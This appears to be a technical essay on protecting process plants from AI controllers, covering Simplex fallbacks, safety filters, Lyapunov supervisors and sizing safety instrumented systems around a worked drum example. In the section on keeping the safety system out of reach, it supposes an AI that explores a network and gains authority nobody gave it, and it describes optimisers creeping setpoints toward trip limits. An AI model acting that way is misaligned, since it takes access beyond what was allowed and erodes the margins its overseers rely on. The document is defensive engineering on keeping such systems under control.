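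The backup plan for a drum has to end in feedback control. *Model predictive shielding* uses this kind of backup. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), the shield simulates the backup controller from the state that the AI's next command would produce, and accepts the command only if the backup reaches a known invariant set within a fixed number of steps. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) describes a backup in which a recovery policy brings the system near an equilibrium and a linear feedback controller then holds it there. On the drum, the recovery policy could open the valve until the level falls to 2.0 m. The PI controller would then start afresh with a setpoint of 1.5 m, and with an inflow of 2.2 m³/min the level would dip to about 1.4 m before settling.

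### Retraining the AI and handing control back

In the traditional Simplex architecture, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. Their *Neural Simplex* allows control to return to the AI. While the baseline runs the plant, the AI keeps proposing commands in *shadow mode*, but these are not sent to the valve. A simulation predicts the effect of each command, and training penalises those that would have taken the plant outside the recoverable region.

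The decision module can return control to the retrained AI once a simulation of the AI running the plant for a number of steps shows that no override would occur, or once the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. The owner needs only a small additional proof that the module never returns control in a state where it would immediately have to take over again. The number of simulated steps or the distance from the boundary does not affect safety, so engineers can choose it for smooth operation.

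Retraining the AI cannot weaken the safety argument, but it can make the AI perform worse. The simulation used for retraining has to resemble the plant.

Phan and colleagues also compared two ways of training an AI controller on overrides, using a simulated inverted pendulum and a million time steps for each. In one, the baseline's command replaced each unrecoverable command and became the training example. In the other, the AI's unrecoverable command stayed in the training data with a large penalty. They then tested the controllers from 1,000 random starting states without any correction. Those trained on the baseline's corrections produced an unrecoverable command in every test, while those trained with penalties never did. A refinery is very different from a pendulum, but the result probably applies there too. If a protective layer corrects an AI during training without penalizing it,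 the AI may never learn where the limits are.

### Safety filters

A Simplex decision module either passes the AI's command or discards it. A *safety filter* changes it as little as possible. At each step the filter solves

$$\min_u\; |u - u_{AI}|^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety condition on } u.$$

On the drum with a fast valve, the filter enforces the minimum outflow set by the valve condition for direct actuation. If the AI commands a closed outlet at 2.9 m, the filter sets the outflow to 1.4 m³/min, while the crude Simplex fallback would open the valve to 4 m³/min.

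Filters and switches are both forms of what machine-learning researchers call *shielding*. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) requires a shield to be correct by its own definition of safety and to interfere as little as possible. A shield can also act before the AI chooses, by limiting it to safe actions. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) uses this approach during training, but the method needs a model of the environment to guarantee safety.

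The owner of a filter must prove that every state the filter allows has at least one permitted command, and that the filter will find one before the deadline. This gets difficult when there are many constraints. In *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*, Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues split the shield for a small isolated power grid into separate units because a single shield covering all the constraints was too complex to build.

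According to Hobbs and colleagues, well-designed filters give smoother commands than switches but take more computation. On the drum, a filter can also hold the level just below the trip. If the AI fails and keeps commanding a shut outlet while the inflow is 2.0 m³/min, the filter lets the level rise until the minimum outflow equals the inflow, at 2.975 m. The level then stays 2.5 cm below the trip for as long as the fault lasts, and any small disturbance outside the normal range will trip the drum. A Simplex switch would take the AI out of service and bring the level down. An owner can get some of the benefits of both by using a filter for occasional corrections and a full takeover when the corrections persist.

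### Slow processes and points of no return

Most of this work is about vehicles and robots. Hobbs and colleagues' table of published applications includes aircraft, spacecraft, cars, robot arms and walking machines, but no process plant. Plants are slow, so a plant's decision module usually has time to run a long simulation or check a second sensor. If the AI shuts the drum's outlet when the level is 1.5 m, the level takes 70 seconds to reach 2.78 m. The F-16 system's designers, by contrast, wanted it to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, so that it would not interrupt pilots who were about to act themselves.

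A slow process needs a longer forecast, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become less accurate as the recovery gets longer. The time available for recovery can also shrink quickly in a reactor whose reaction releases heat.

In an invented example, the reaction in a stirred reactor releases 100 kW of heat at 80 °C, and this doubles with every 10 °C rise. At its coldest, the cooling jacket removes 5 kW for each degree the reactor is above 20 °C. At 80 °C the jacket can therefore remove 300 kW, three times what the reaction releases. At 100 °C both figures are 400 kW. Above that temperature, the reaction releases heat faster than the jacket can remove it, even with the cooling valve fully open. The temperature then climbs until the reactants run out or something other than the jacket stops it.

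Suppose the AI cuts off the cooling at 80 °C, and the contents need 8 MJ to warm by one degree. The reactor reaches 95 °C in about 12 minutes and the 100 °C limit two minutes later. If the jacket needs two minutes to cool down, the fallback must act before 95 °C. A takeover at 97 °C would be too late, though it would look prudent to someone who knew only the limit.

Recycle streams can hide a point of no return in another part of the plant. Many plants separate unreacted feed from the product and return it to the reactor. If fresh feed enters at 10 tonnes an hour and the reactor converts half of what passes through it, the recycle settles at 10 tonnes an hour. If the AI lets conversion fall to a quarter, the recycle grows to 30. A column that can separate only 25 will run out of capacity before then, and restoring the reactor's temperature will not immediately clear the backlog. The recoverable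 region therefore has to include every unit in the loop. The fallback also has to take over all the AI's valves in the loop at once, or the AI will keep adjusting the column for a reactor it no longer controls.

### Valve positions that are not safe to hold

When a control block sheds to manual, it holds the last valve position. This is a safe response to a failed AI only if the process tends to settle by itself. The drum does not, and neither does the reactor above 80 °C with its cooling fixed at the normal rate. A furnace's tubes will overheat if the fuel valve stays in the same position after the feed has stopped.

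Moving the valve to an extreme and leaving it there can be just as bad. Opening the outlet keeps the drum from overfilling, but leaving it open empties the drum from 3.0 m in 3.3 minutes, after which gas could blow through into equipment built for liquid. The fallback for a process plant is therefore usually a short procedure with an ending, like the two-stage recovery above, and the proof has to cover how the procedure ends.

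### Repeated switching

If the decision module returns control to the AI too readily, control can alternate indefinitely between a failed AI and a sound baseline. Suppose the AI always commands the outlet valve to shut, the inflow is 2.2 m³/min, and the module hands back control whenever the level drops below 2.78 m. The level rises to 3.0 m during the 12-second delay, falls back in 15 seconds, and the AI shuts the valve again. The valve would swing between shut and fully open more than 3,000 times a day. This would wear out the valve, even though the safety proof still holds because the level never exceeds 3.0 m.

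A gap between the two thresholds reduces the problem. If the module waits until the level is down to 1.5 m before handing back control, the swings fall to about 475 a day, which is still far too many. Phan and colleagues' simulation test would work better because it would predict that this AI is about to shut the valve. The simplest fix is what Hobbs and colleagues call a *latched* design, in which the baseline keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as an operator's approval. The "no return" options for mode shedding work the same way. An owner might allow one automatic handback per shift and require approval after that.

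### The operator as fallback

Many owners will name the operator as the fallback, sometimes because no automatic controller can run the unit. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much time the operator has. If an alarm sounds at 2.0 m and the AI has shut the outlet, the operator has 43 seconds before the level passes 2.78 m. In that time they have to notice the alarm, decide that the AI is at fault and not the sensor, change the block's mode and enter a sensible outflow. If the outflow is instead stuck at 2.0 m³/min while the inflow is 2.2 m³/min, the operator has 10 minutes from the same alarm until the trip.

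Operators lose practice at manual control when an AI runs the plant well. An operator who used to adjust a column every few minutes may not touch it for months. The AI will probably hand back control during an upset it could not handle, so the operator's first manual session in months will also be the hardest. Regular shifts without the AI would maintain the skill but somewhat reduce plant performance, and a training simulator can cover upsets that nobody wants to cause on purpose. It is better still for an automatic fallback to bring the plant to a steady condition first, so that the operator has more time to decide what to do next.

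Operators also decide whether the fallback stays switched on. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn off the F-16's collision-avoidance system. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. Pilots came to trust it partly because it used a manoeuvre they had learned themselves. A plant monitor that takes control of the drum at 2.0 m, when it could wait until 2.78 m, adds nominal margin, but operators may well disable it after a few needless takeovers.

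### Lyapunov-based fallbacks for learned process controllers

The published process example closest to Simplex is a 2026 *AIChE Journal* paper by Cui, Khodaverdian and Christofides on reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems. According to the summary in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a supervisory layer accepts the learned controller's action only if it meets set conditions for safety and *Lyapunov stability*. Otherwise the layer switches to a stabilising controller or to a Lyapunov-based economic MPC, which optimises economic performance instead of closeness to a setpoint. The economic MPC matters commercially because optimisation can continue after the layer rejects the AI's action.

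A *Lyapunov function* measures how far the plant is from its resting point, a little like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every permitted action makes the function fall, the plant must approach the resting point. For the drum, with a resting level of 1.5 m, one such function is $V = (h - 1.5)^2$. The mass balance gives

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = (h - 1.5)(q_{in} - u),$$

so $V$ falls whenever the outflow exceeds the inflow above 1.5 m, or is less than the inflow below it. If the supervisor knows only that the inflow is between 1.8 and 2.2 m³/min, it has to require more than 2.2 above 1.5 m and less than 1.8 below.

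If this rule applied everywhere, the AI would be pointless, because the supervisor would reject any attempt to run the drum at another level. The supervisor could let the AI pursue profit freely between, say, 0.6 and 2.4 m, and apply the Lyapunov condition that $V$ must fall only outside that band. With a fast valve and a 15-second cycle, the worst command at 2.4 m raises the level to 2.68 m before the supervisor rejects the next one.

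Safe regions are much harder to derive for a real reactor. Hobbs and colleagues note that Lyapunov functions are typically difficult to find and that the safe regions engineers derive for complex systems can be much smaller than necessary. Some related methods have different requirements. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) gave a learned controller for a simulated chemical reactor a *control invariant set*, a set of states in which some permitted action can always keep the plant. They used the set both in training and to correct commands online. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (2024) pairs a learning agent with a stabilising controller and uses the agent's own estimate of future costs as the Lyapunov function, without needing a plant model.

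Another option is to put the Lyapunov condition into the training and omit the fallback. Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, and report better safety and stability without having to solve an extra optimisation problem. The controller needs less computation to run, but a condition applied only in training does not stop a bad command during operation. For an unstable reactor, an owner would want the runtime check as well.

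### What the fallback needs under each arrangement

For fallback, setpoint authority and direct actuation differ mainly in whether the baseline controller is already running. Under setpoint authority, the level loop never stops, so the fallback only has to give it a sensible setpoint.

| | Setpoint authority | Direct actuation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline controller | The level loop, already in control of the valve | A separate controller that has to take over the valve |
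| Holding the AI's last command | Safe if the setpoint limits or governor allowed it | Unsafe on the drum at any outflow |
| Time to act after the worst command at 1.5 m | No deadline while the loop works | 70 seconds |
| Starting point | The current setpoint, moved slowly to a stored one | A trusted outflow, not the AI's last |
| Main proof | The loop stays safe for all permitted setpoints | The baseline can recover from every state the decision module allows, after delays |
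| Signs of a faulty baseline | Poor level control, visible every day | None until a takeover or a test |

The last row is easy to overlook. Operators notice a badly tuned level loop within hours if it is in use, but a dormant loop can keep a wrong gain or a missing connection for years. An owner who relies on a dormant loop should therefore schedule real takeovers during calm operation.

Fallback can be complicated even when the AI only changes setpoints. If it controls several setpoints with a joint limit, as in the electrolyser, the control system has to return them to safe values in the right order. A learned supervisor may also need more protection than the loops beneath it provide. In *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression*, Neto, Giraldo and colleagues (2026) placed a learned supervisor above PI controllers on a simulated offshore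 compression system and concluded that it still needed additional safety mechanisms.

Owners tend to choose direct actuation for units that conventional loops cannot run well, and those units have the weakest baseline controllers. But the baseline only has to keep the unit safe. A distillation column that no PID scheme can keep on specification can often go to *total reflux*, in which the feed stops, all the condensed vapour returns to the column and no product leaves. The column can stay in this state for hours while people work out what went wrong. If a unit has no such holding state and no controller that can stabilise it, the fallback has to shut the unit down whenever it takes over from the AI. The owner should estimate the cost of those shutdowns before giving the AI direct control of the valves.

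## What the independent safety system must still catch

Setpoint limits, governors and fallback controllers usually run on the plant's ordinary control system, so a failed sensor, valve or controller can stop them from working. The safety instrumented system (SIS) then has to stop the drum from overflowing. Engineers design the SIS around estimates of how often it will have to act and how quickly a fault can develop. An AI system can make both estimates wrong without interacting with the SIS.

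Suppose the drum's SIS acts by closing its own shut-off valve on the inlet when the level reaches 3.0 m.

### Sizing a safety function

The plant's owner first decides how often an overflow would be tolerable, say once in 1,000 years. An overflow needs a demand on the SIS and a failure of the SIS to respond, so its frequency is roughly

$$f_{\text{overflow}} \approx f_{\text{demand}} \times \text{PFD},$$

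where PFD is the probability of failure on demand. If the level loop fails dangerously once in ten years, the SIS faces 0.1 demands a year and needs a PFD of 0.01. The SIS must also finish acting within the process safety time, which for the drum runs from the original failure to the overflow.

The estimate of one failure in ten years is close to the best the owner may assume. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, sets the limit. Its first edition (2003), reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), doesn't allow anyone to assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for ordinary control, or about 0.09 failures a year. An owner who claims a better rate must design, test and document the control loop as a safety function.

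The limit remains in the current edition, according to the safety consultancy Kenexis, whose president sits on one of the committees that develop the standard. He calls it pessimistic because it implies that a plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year. But he defends it because people can change ordinary loops with little supervision. For example, an operator can put a loop in manual without review.

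### How many demands the AI adds

Under setpoint authority, an AI that stays within proven limits adds no demands on the SIS while the level loop works. With direct actuation, its mistakes can trigger the trip. Suppose it drives the level to 3.0 m twice a year, perhaps during upsets its training did not cover. The SIS then faces 2.1 demands a year instead of 0.1. With the same PFD of 0.01, the formula gives 0.021 overflows a year, or one every 48 years, which is 21 times the rate under setpoint authority.

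The formula overstates the increase, because it is meant for rare demands. An SIS usually fails silently, and the fault stays hidden until a test or a demand reveals it. If staff test the drum's SIS once a year, a PFD of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.02 dangerous failures a year, since each fault stays hidden for six months on average. The drum cannot overflow more often than the SIS fails, however many demands there are. With failure rate $\lambda$, demand rate $d$ and test interval $T$, a closer estimate is

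$$f_{\text{overflow}} = \lambda\left[1 - \frac{1 - e^{-dT}}{dT}\right].$$

This gives 0.0116 overflows a year, about 12 times the original figure.

The 2003 edition sets the boundary at one demand a year, above which engineers should normally judge a safety function by its dangerous failure rate, as they would if it controlled the process continuously. To meet the owner's target, the drum's SIS would then need a dangerous failure rate below 0.001 a year, a twentieth of its present rate. That probably requires new sensors, new valves or more frequent tests, though the owner may have budgeted for the change as software.

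The figure of two demands a year is invented, and a real owner would struggle to find a better one. The standard separates random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can predict, from *systematic* failures, which come from mistakes in design or software and can't be predicted statistically in the same way. A neural network that shuts the outlet in some unusual situation is a systematic failure. Its rate depends on how often the situation arises, and retraining can change that rate.

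Operating experience also accumulates slowly. If demands arrive at random, an owner needs about 30 years without a demand to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1 a year. Evidence that the rate is higher can come sooner. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more demands in the first year would be about 1 in 200, so an owner who sees two should stop relying on the estimate. The SIS specification has to state the assumed sources and rate of demands, so staff can compare the trip log with those assumptions. The log of fallback takeovers fills up faster and is probably a better early warning.

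### How fast the SIS has to act

The most obvious risk of direct actuation is that the AI might shut the outlet valve, which would fill the drum at the same speed as a valve that sticks shut under an ordinary level loop. With an inflow of 2.2 m³/min, the level rises 1.1 m a minute and takes 55 seconds to go from the trip at 3.0 m to the top of the drum at 4.0 m. An SIS designed for a stuck outlet valve is therefore fast enough for an AI that controls only that valve.

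An AI that also controls the inlet valve can open it and shut the outlet valve. The inflow is then 3.5 m³/min, the level rises 1.75 m per minute, and the SIS has only 34 seconds to respond.

| Fault | Level when it starts | Time to the trip | Time from trip to overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet shut, inflow 2.2 m³/min | 1.5 m | 82 s | 55 s |
| Outlet shut, inflow 2.2 m³/min | 2.6 m | 22 s | 55 s |
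| Outlet shut, inlet fully open | 1.5 m | 51 s | 34 s |
| Outlet shut, inlet fully open | 2.6 m | 14 s | 34 s |

Suppose the SIS takes 45 seconds to stop the inflow, and the full flow continues until then. If only the outlet is shut, the level peaks at 3.83 m. If the inlet is also fully open, the drum overflows for 11 seconds and spills about 0.6 m³.

Hazard studies often leave out such combinations because they would need two independent failures at once. That is reasonable for separate control loops. If each valve fails in the dangerous direction once in ten years and stays that way for eight hours, the two failures overlap about once in 55,000 years.

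The calculation no longer applies when one program commands both valves. Suppose the level sensor drifts until it reads far too low. The AI concludes that the drum is nearly empty and reasonably opens the inlet and shuts the outlet. A single sensor fault has then produced the dangerous combination while both valves work perfectly, so a study that checks the equipment for broken parts may miss it.

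Setpoint authority over both flows is less dangerous than direct actuation. If the AI suddenly raised the inflow to 3.5 m³/min with the level setpoint at 2.6 m, the level loop would open the outlet. The safety instrumented system (SIS) would trip the plant, but even without a trip the level would peak at 3.42 m.

If an AI controls both valves on a drum, the owner can buy a faster shut-off valve or lower the trip to 2.6 m. Lowering the trip gives the SIS 48 seconds but reduces the working range. A restriction in the inlet pipe, which software cannot override, would give the SIS 50 seconds if it limited the inflow to 2.4 m³/min.

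The standard requires the SIS specification to identify conditions that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several relief systems discharging to one flare. Engineers may have sized the flare assuming that separate units rarely trip together. An AI that runs all the units could upset them all with one bad decision.

### Slow moves towards the trip

An AI can also increase the demand rate through small, gradual changes. Suppose it has setpoint authority and raises the drum's level setpoint by 1 cm a day, because a fuller drum gives the downstream unit a steadier supply. Each change is well within the rate limit, and no operator would question it. After 110 days the setpoint has gone from 1.5 m to 2.6 m, the highest value the clamp allows.

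The plant became less safe on about day 68, when the setpoint passed 2.18 m, the highest level from which the loop can absorb a jump in inflow to 3.5 m³/min. If such a jump occurs once in ten years, demands on the SIS have doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. An operator or fallback controller also has less time to respond, because a stuck outlet valve now causes a trip in 22 seconds instead of 82.

Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, describes an attack in which an intruder who has corrupted the AI's objective could move setpoints, delay maintenance and change alarm priorities in steps that are each plausible but together use up the plant's margin. An uncorrupted optimiser will also tend to move towards a limit, because profit often increases in that direction.

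The SIS cannot detect the loss of margin because it only compares the level with 3.0 m. A check that compares today's setpoint with yesterday's will not detect it either. The control system has to compare the setpoint with a fixed reference, such as the level assumed in the hazard study, and raise an alarm when the difference becomes too large.

### Shared sensors and valves

The formula for the overflow frequency assumes that whatever causes a demand leaves the SIS working. Sharing equipment breaks this assumption. Suppose the AI, the fallback controller and the SIS all use one level sensor, which fails by reading low once in 50 years. When it fails, the AI lets the level rise, and the low reading keeps the fallback from taking over and the SIS from tripping. Every such failure causes an overflow, so the sensor alone causes 0.02 overflows a year, 20 times the target of 0.001.

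The standard forbids this kind of sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable, and it gives sensors and valves as the usual examples. Plants without AI have this problem too, but AI gives engineers new reasons to share, because a model often predicts better with more inputs, such as the SIS's level reading. The standard allows the SIS to send information to the control system if safety does not suffer. But if the AI relies on that level reading, a sensor that drifts low can both cause the demand on the SIS and prevent the trip. Even read-only access therefore needs a review.

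People who build models may not know to ask for an independent safety system. In *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Havtil, which regulates Norway's offshore petroleum industry, reports worrying examples of weak risk management there, especially when specialists without adequate knowledge of major accidents develop the AI systems.

For a similar reason, the drum's SIS has a separate shut-off valve. If it relied on the AI's inlet valve to stop the inflow, a valve stuck open would both flood the drum and defeat the trip. An AI that moves the inlet valve thousands of times a day would also wear it out sooner.

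Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* gives the current definition of a common cause failure, in which a single event makes different devices fail at the same time and neither failure causes the other. For example, the same deposits can clog two level sensors on separate connections to the drum. A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar instead of pressure, would help more than a duplicate. The AI's command to both valves does not fit the definition because neither valve has failed, so a review that follows the wording closely could overlook it.

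### When a runtime monitor counts as protection

A runtime monitor that takes over from the AI should reduce the number of demands that reach the SIS. Analysts call the permitted reduction *credit*. According to Kenexis, the 2003 edition required credit for protection in the ordinary control system to be below a factor of 10, and the current edition allows up to and including 10. The limit applies even to a monitor with a mathematical safety proof, because the proof does not cover a crashed processor or a monitor that somebody switched off and forgot to switch back on.

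The current edition also allows an analyst to credit at most two protective functions in the control system for any one chain of events, or only one if the control system caused the demand.

Kenexis illustrates this with a fired heater, in which a liquid flows through tubes above a flame. If the flow fails, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system may include the flow loop, an alarm for hot tubes and an automatic reduction of the flame to a minimum. If a pump failure stops the flow, the owner can claim credit for both the alarm and the flame reduction. If the flow loop caused the problem, the owner can claim credit for only one of them, and probably not for the flame reduction if it uses the loop's flow sensor.

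An AI that controls the drum performs ordinary control, so on a cautious reading, any demand it places on the safety system counts as caused by the control system. The owner can then claim credit for the monitor or for an operator alarm in the same system, but not both. An owner might argue that an AI on its own server is a separate cause, which would allow credit for both. I expect a safety assessor to question how separate the AI is when its commands pass through the same control blocks.

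The monitor can be credited only if it addresses a specific hazard, is independent, testable, auditable and secure, and changes to it go through formal review. Kenexis's rule of thumb is that two functions in one control system may share only the processor, and need separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves. A standby controller that takes over when the first one fails does not count as independent, because the two share parts and an undetected fault would never trigger the switch.

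The drum's fallback does not fully meet this rule because it opens the same outlet valve that the AI uses. It deserves no credit as protection against a stuck valve. The case for crediting it is stronger when a working valve receives a bad command, but a strict assessor might still require a second outlet.

With full credit, the monitor reduces the AI's two demands a year to 0.2. The other 0.1 demands a year remain because they come from equipment faults that the monitor cannot fix.

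| Arrangement | Demands on the SIS per year | Overflows per year at a PFD of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Level loop, or AI with setpoint authority at 1.5 m | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| AI with setpoint authority at 2.6 m | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Direct actuation with a credited monitor | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Direct actuation without credit for the monitor | 2.1 | 0.012 to 0.021 |

If the AI depends on a safety filter to correct its commands every day, the filter has become part of normal control. Its failure would place a demand on the independent safety system, so the owner cannot also count the filter as protection against that demand.

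An owner who wants more credit has to build the monitor to the safety standard. This is practical for a monitor that compares the level with 2.78 m, because engineers can program it in the simple block or ladder languages that IEC 61511 covers. Credit is harder to get for monitors that simulate the plant or solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, because they would probably need a general-purpose language, for which IEC 61511 refers developers to IEC 61508.

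### Keeping the SIS out of the AI's reach

Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues that the risk from an AI comes from its authority rather than its capability. However well it understands a reactor, it is harmless until someone lets it influence the reactor. He contrasts AI safety, which tries to make the AI trustworthy, with process safety, which assumes that any operator, controller or sensor will eventually be wrong. It follows that the AI may optimise the plant but must have no authority over the functions that protect it. It should not be able to change trip settings or shutdown logic, or to suppress or bypass a safety function.

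The argument rests on engineering principle rather than incident data, but the standard supports it. Under the 2003 edition, programming access to non-safety software must not be able to cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. The 2016 edition, IEC's *Functional safety*, also requires a security risk assessment.

A capable AI may acquire authority that nobody gave it. A system that can write code and explore a network might find an engineering workstation with a weak password. A permission setting is therefore poor protection for the safety instrumented system (SIS). Physical barriers are better, such as a one-way link for data leaving the SIS and a key switch that staff must turn before anyone can change its program.

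Besides the trip setting, the owner has to consider sensor ranges, resets and maintenance scheduling. Someone who can change a sensor's range can make 3.0 m read as 2.5 m. The standard requires the SIS to hold the plant in its safe state until someone resets it, and an AI with access to the reset could restart the inflow before anyone had found the fault. Even an AI with no connection to the SIS can weaken it by postponing maintenance. Delaying the annual test of the drum's SIS by a year doubles the average PFD to 0.02.

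### Coordinating the controller with the safety system

Complete separation also causes problems. Suppose the AI shuts the outlet and the fallback takes over too late. The level reaches 3.0 m, the SIS closes the inlet, and the fallback drives the outlet fully open. Each response is correct, but with no inflow the drum empties in 90 seconds and lets gas through the outlet. The fallback therefore needs a signal that the SIS has acted.

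Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *On integration of feedback control and safety systems*, studied this kind of interaction in two simulated processes. One was a reactor in which methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, reacts with water and can overheat uncontrollably. They designed a specific action for the model predictive controller to take after a large feed disturbance activated the safety system.

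The other process, described in the conference talk *On Integration of Feedback Control and Safety Systems* (2018), was a high-pressure drum that separates vapour from liquid and has a pressure relief valve to protect it. When the valve opens, the vapour has a second way out, so the drum responds differently and the old controller settings may no longer suit it. Changing one PI controller's settings depending on whether the safety system was active gave better control than keeping them fixed.

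Related work from the same group tries to keep the safety system from activating. In *Process Operational Safety via Integrated Design of Control and Safety Systems*, Zhang developed a *Safeness Index*, a function that the predictive controller has to keep within a limit. In *Two Case Studies on the Operational Safety of Chemical Processes*, Garcia (2021) used such a controller to keep a simulated high-pressure drum from opening its relief valve. In *Accounting for Safety System Activation within Economic Model Predictive Control*, Albalawi, Wu and colleagues (2017) addressed the same problem for controllers that optimise profit.

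Coordinating the controller with the SIS has the benefit of reducing demands, but it can weaken the independence that makes the SIS worth having. A controller given the exact trip point can run closer to it. If it also uses the SIS's own sensor to measure how close it is, a fault in that sensor can give both systems a wrong reading. An owner who sees few trips may also be tempted to assume a lower demand rate and buy a cheaper SIS. The limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour is meant to prevent this.

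A one-way link from the SIS to the controller provides most of the benefit without these risks. The controller can receive a signal that the inlet has closed and adjust, but the SIS must work equally well if the link fails or the controller doesn't respond. On the drum, a fallback that reads the trip signal should stop the outlet from draining the vessel. If that signal fails, a separate low-level trip with its own outlet valve must stop the draining.

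### Which layer catches which failure

| Cause | Setpoint authority | Direct actuation |
|---|---|---|
| AI sends a dangerous value | Setpoint limits or governor | Runtime monitor, then the SIS |
| AI stops sending commands | Level loop keeps working | Watchdog and fallback controller, then the SIS |
| Outlet valve sticks shut | SIS, within 55 seconds | SIS, within 55 seconds |
| AI opens the inlet and shuts the outlet | Cannot happen while the loops work | Runtime monitor, then the SIS within 34 seconds |
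| Control system's level sensor reads low | SIS, through its own sensor | Monitor if it has its own sensor, then the SIS |
| Sensor shared with the SIS reads low | No automatic layer | No automatic layer, unless the monitor has its own sensor |
| Operating level creeps upwards | Clamp set low enough, or an alarm against a fixed reference; otherwise more trips | A limit on the operating level, or the same alarm; otherwise more trips |
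| Outlet stays open after the SIS closes the inlet | Level loop; low-level trip if the loop has failed | Fallback that reads the trip signal, then the low-level trip |
| AI or an intruder changes the trip setting | No automatic layer; only a barrier to write access prevents it | No automatic layer; only a barrier to write access prevents it |

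## Simulation studies of the two arrangements

The drum calculations show what each arrangement could do in the worst case. Researchers have also trained AI controllers for both arrangements and measured their performance, nearly always on simulated plants. Only one of the studies below tests the same learning method with both kinds of authority on the same industrial process.

### Air separation: one method, two positions

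Bloor, Del Rio Chanona and Tsay (2025), in *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling*, simulated an air separation unit that makes nitrogen by cooling air until it liquefies and then distilling it. The unit uses a lot of electricity but can store liquid nitrogen in a tank, so it saves money by producing more when power is cheap and drawing on the tank when power is expensive.

The direct agent set four manipulated variables every 15 minutes, including the flow through the main air compressor. The other agent set only a production target, and a linear MPC moved the same equipment to meet it. Both agents used the same learning algorithm with default settings, the same 17 inputs and the same reward. In simplified form, the reward at each step was

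$$r_t = -\,\text{electricity cost}_t - \lambda \sum_i \max\left(0,\, g_i(x_t)\right),$$

where $g_i$ is how far the plant has gone past limit $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. The limits covered the product's purity, the contents of the tank and a temperature difference in a heat exchanger, which had to stay between 2 and 5 °C. The tank also had to be back at its middle level by the end of the day.

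The agent with setpoint authority learned a good policy in about 4,000 steps, or 42 simulated days, while the direct agent needed nearly 7,000 steps, or 73 days. In the one-day test, both kept the nitrogen pure enough, but the direct agent broke the lower temperature limit at hour 20. Both missed the final tank level, the direct agent by much more because it had stored too little nitrogen early in the day.

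Bloor and colleagues describe the two agents' economic performance as comparable. This is hard to judge from electricity bills, because an agent that ends the day with too little nitrogen has avoided the cost of making the rest.

The two arrangements also differ in more than the AI's authority. The agent above the MPC had to learn one output instead of four, and the MPC had a linear model of the plant and explicit limits. The direct agent had no such model or explicit limits, and could learn about the limits only from penalties. Bloor and colleagues credit both the smaller choice of actions and the MPC's handling of limits. They did not test a direct agent with a safety filter, or the MPC with a simple rule such as "produce more when power is cheap", so the study cannot separate these effects.

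### PID structure without a hierarchy

An earlier study by Bloor and colleagues helps to separate them, because the AI had direct actuation throughout. They compared their control-informed network, whose last layer is a PID calculation, with an ordinary neural network and a fixed-gain PID controller.

The simulated reactor's desired product, B, breaks down if the temperature rises too far. The controllers adjusted the cooling temperature and the feed flow to keep the concentration of B and the volume at their setpoints. Both networks trained on nine setpoints for B, and the fixed gains were optimised over the same setpoints. Each test simulated 25 minutes of operation. Scores closer to zero are better, and a dash means the study gives no score.

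| Test | PID inside the network | Ordinary network | Fixed PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three setpoints, one outside the training range | −1.33 | −2.08 | −1.77 |
| Unmeasured rise in feed concentration | −1.38 | −1.76 | – |
| Setpoint near the maximum concentration of B | −4.04 | – | −6.81 |
| The same, after training on that region | −2.07 | – | – |

The ordinary network did worse than the fixed PID controller in the first test, although it had eight times as many neurons per layer as the control-informed network. The ordinary network received the measurements and setpoints but had to learn that the difference between them mattered. Bloor and colleagues note in their survey that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself provide stability or freedom from offset, which a PI controller gets from its structure.

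The advantage over the fixed PID is less convincing. Bloor and colleagues call it marginal in normal operation and suggest that an over-tuned PID might explain it. The feed test omits the fixed PID, whose feedback would also correct an unmeasured disturbance. The study also does not compare the network with a table of gains for different operating points, which many plants would use to handle the changing behaviour near the maximum.

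Still, adding feedback improved the learned controller without changing its authority. Some of the benefit in the air separation study may therefore have come from the information available to the MPC rather than from its position below the AI.

### A supervisor above PI loops

The gas-compression study by Neto and colleagues tests the opposite case, in which the AI has setpoint authority but the loops beneath it do not account for the important limits. The simulated plant is an offshore platform that separates carbon dioxide from natural gas and compresses both streams. Its compressors share pipework, so a change in one affects the others. PI loops control the pressures and flows, and anti-surge loops recycle gas to keep the flow through a compressor from reversing.

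The learned supervisor read 28 variables and made small changes to four pressure targets and one bypass flow target. It could not override the loops or their protections. Training covered about 17 hours of simulated operation and took 77.5 minutes on an ordinary processor.

In the test, the incoming flow rose suddenly by 20 kg/s. The supervisor reduced the total tracking error by about 54% compared with PI loops with fixed setpoints. It came within 4 to 5% of a nonlinear MPC that adjusted the same setpoints, and the MPC needed about 55 times as much computing time.

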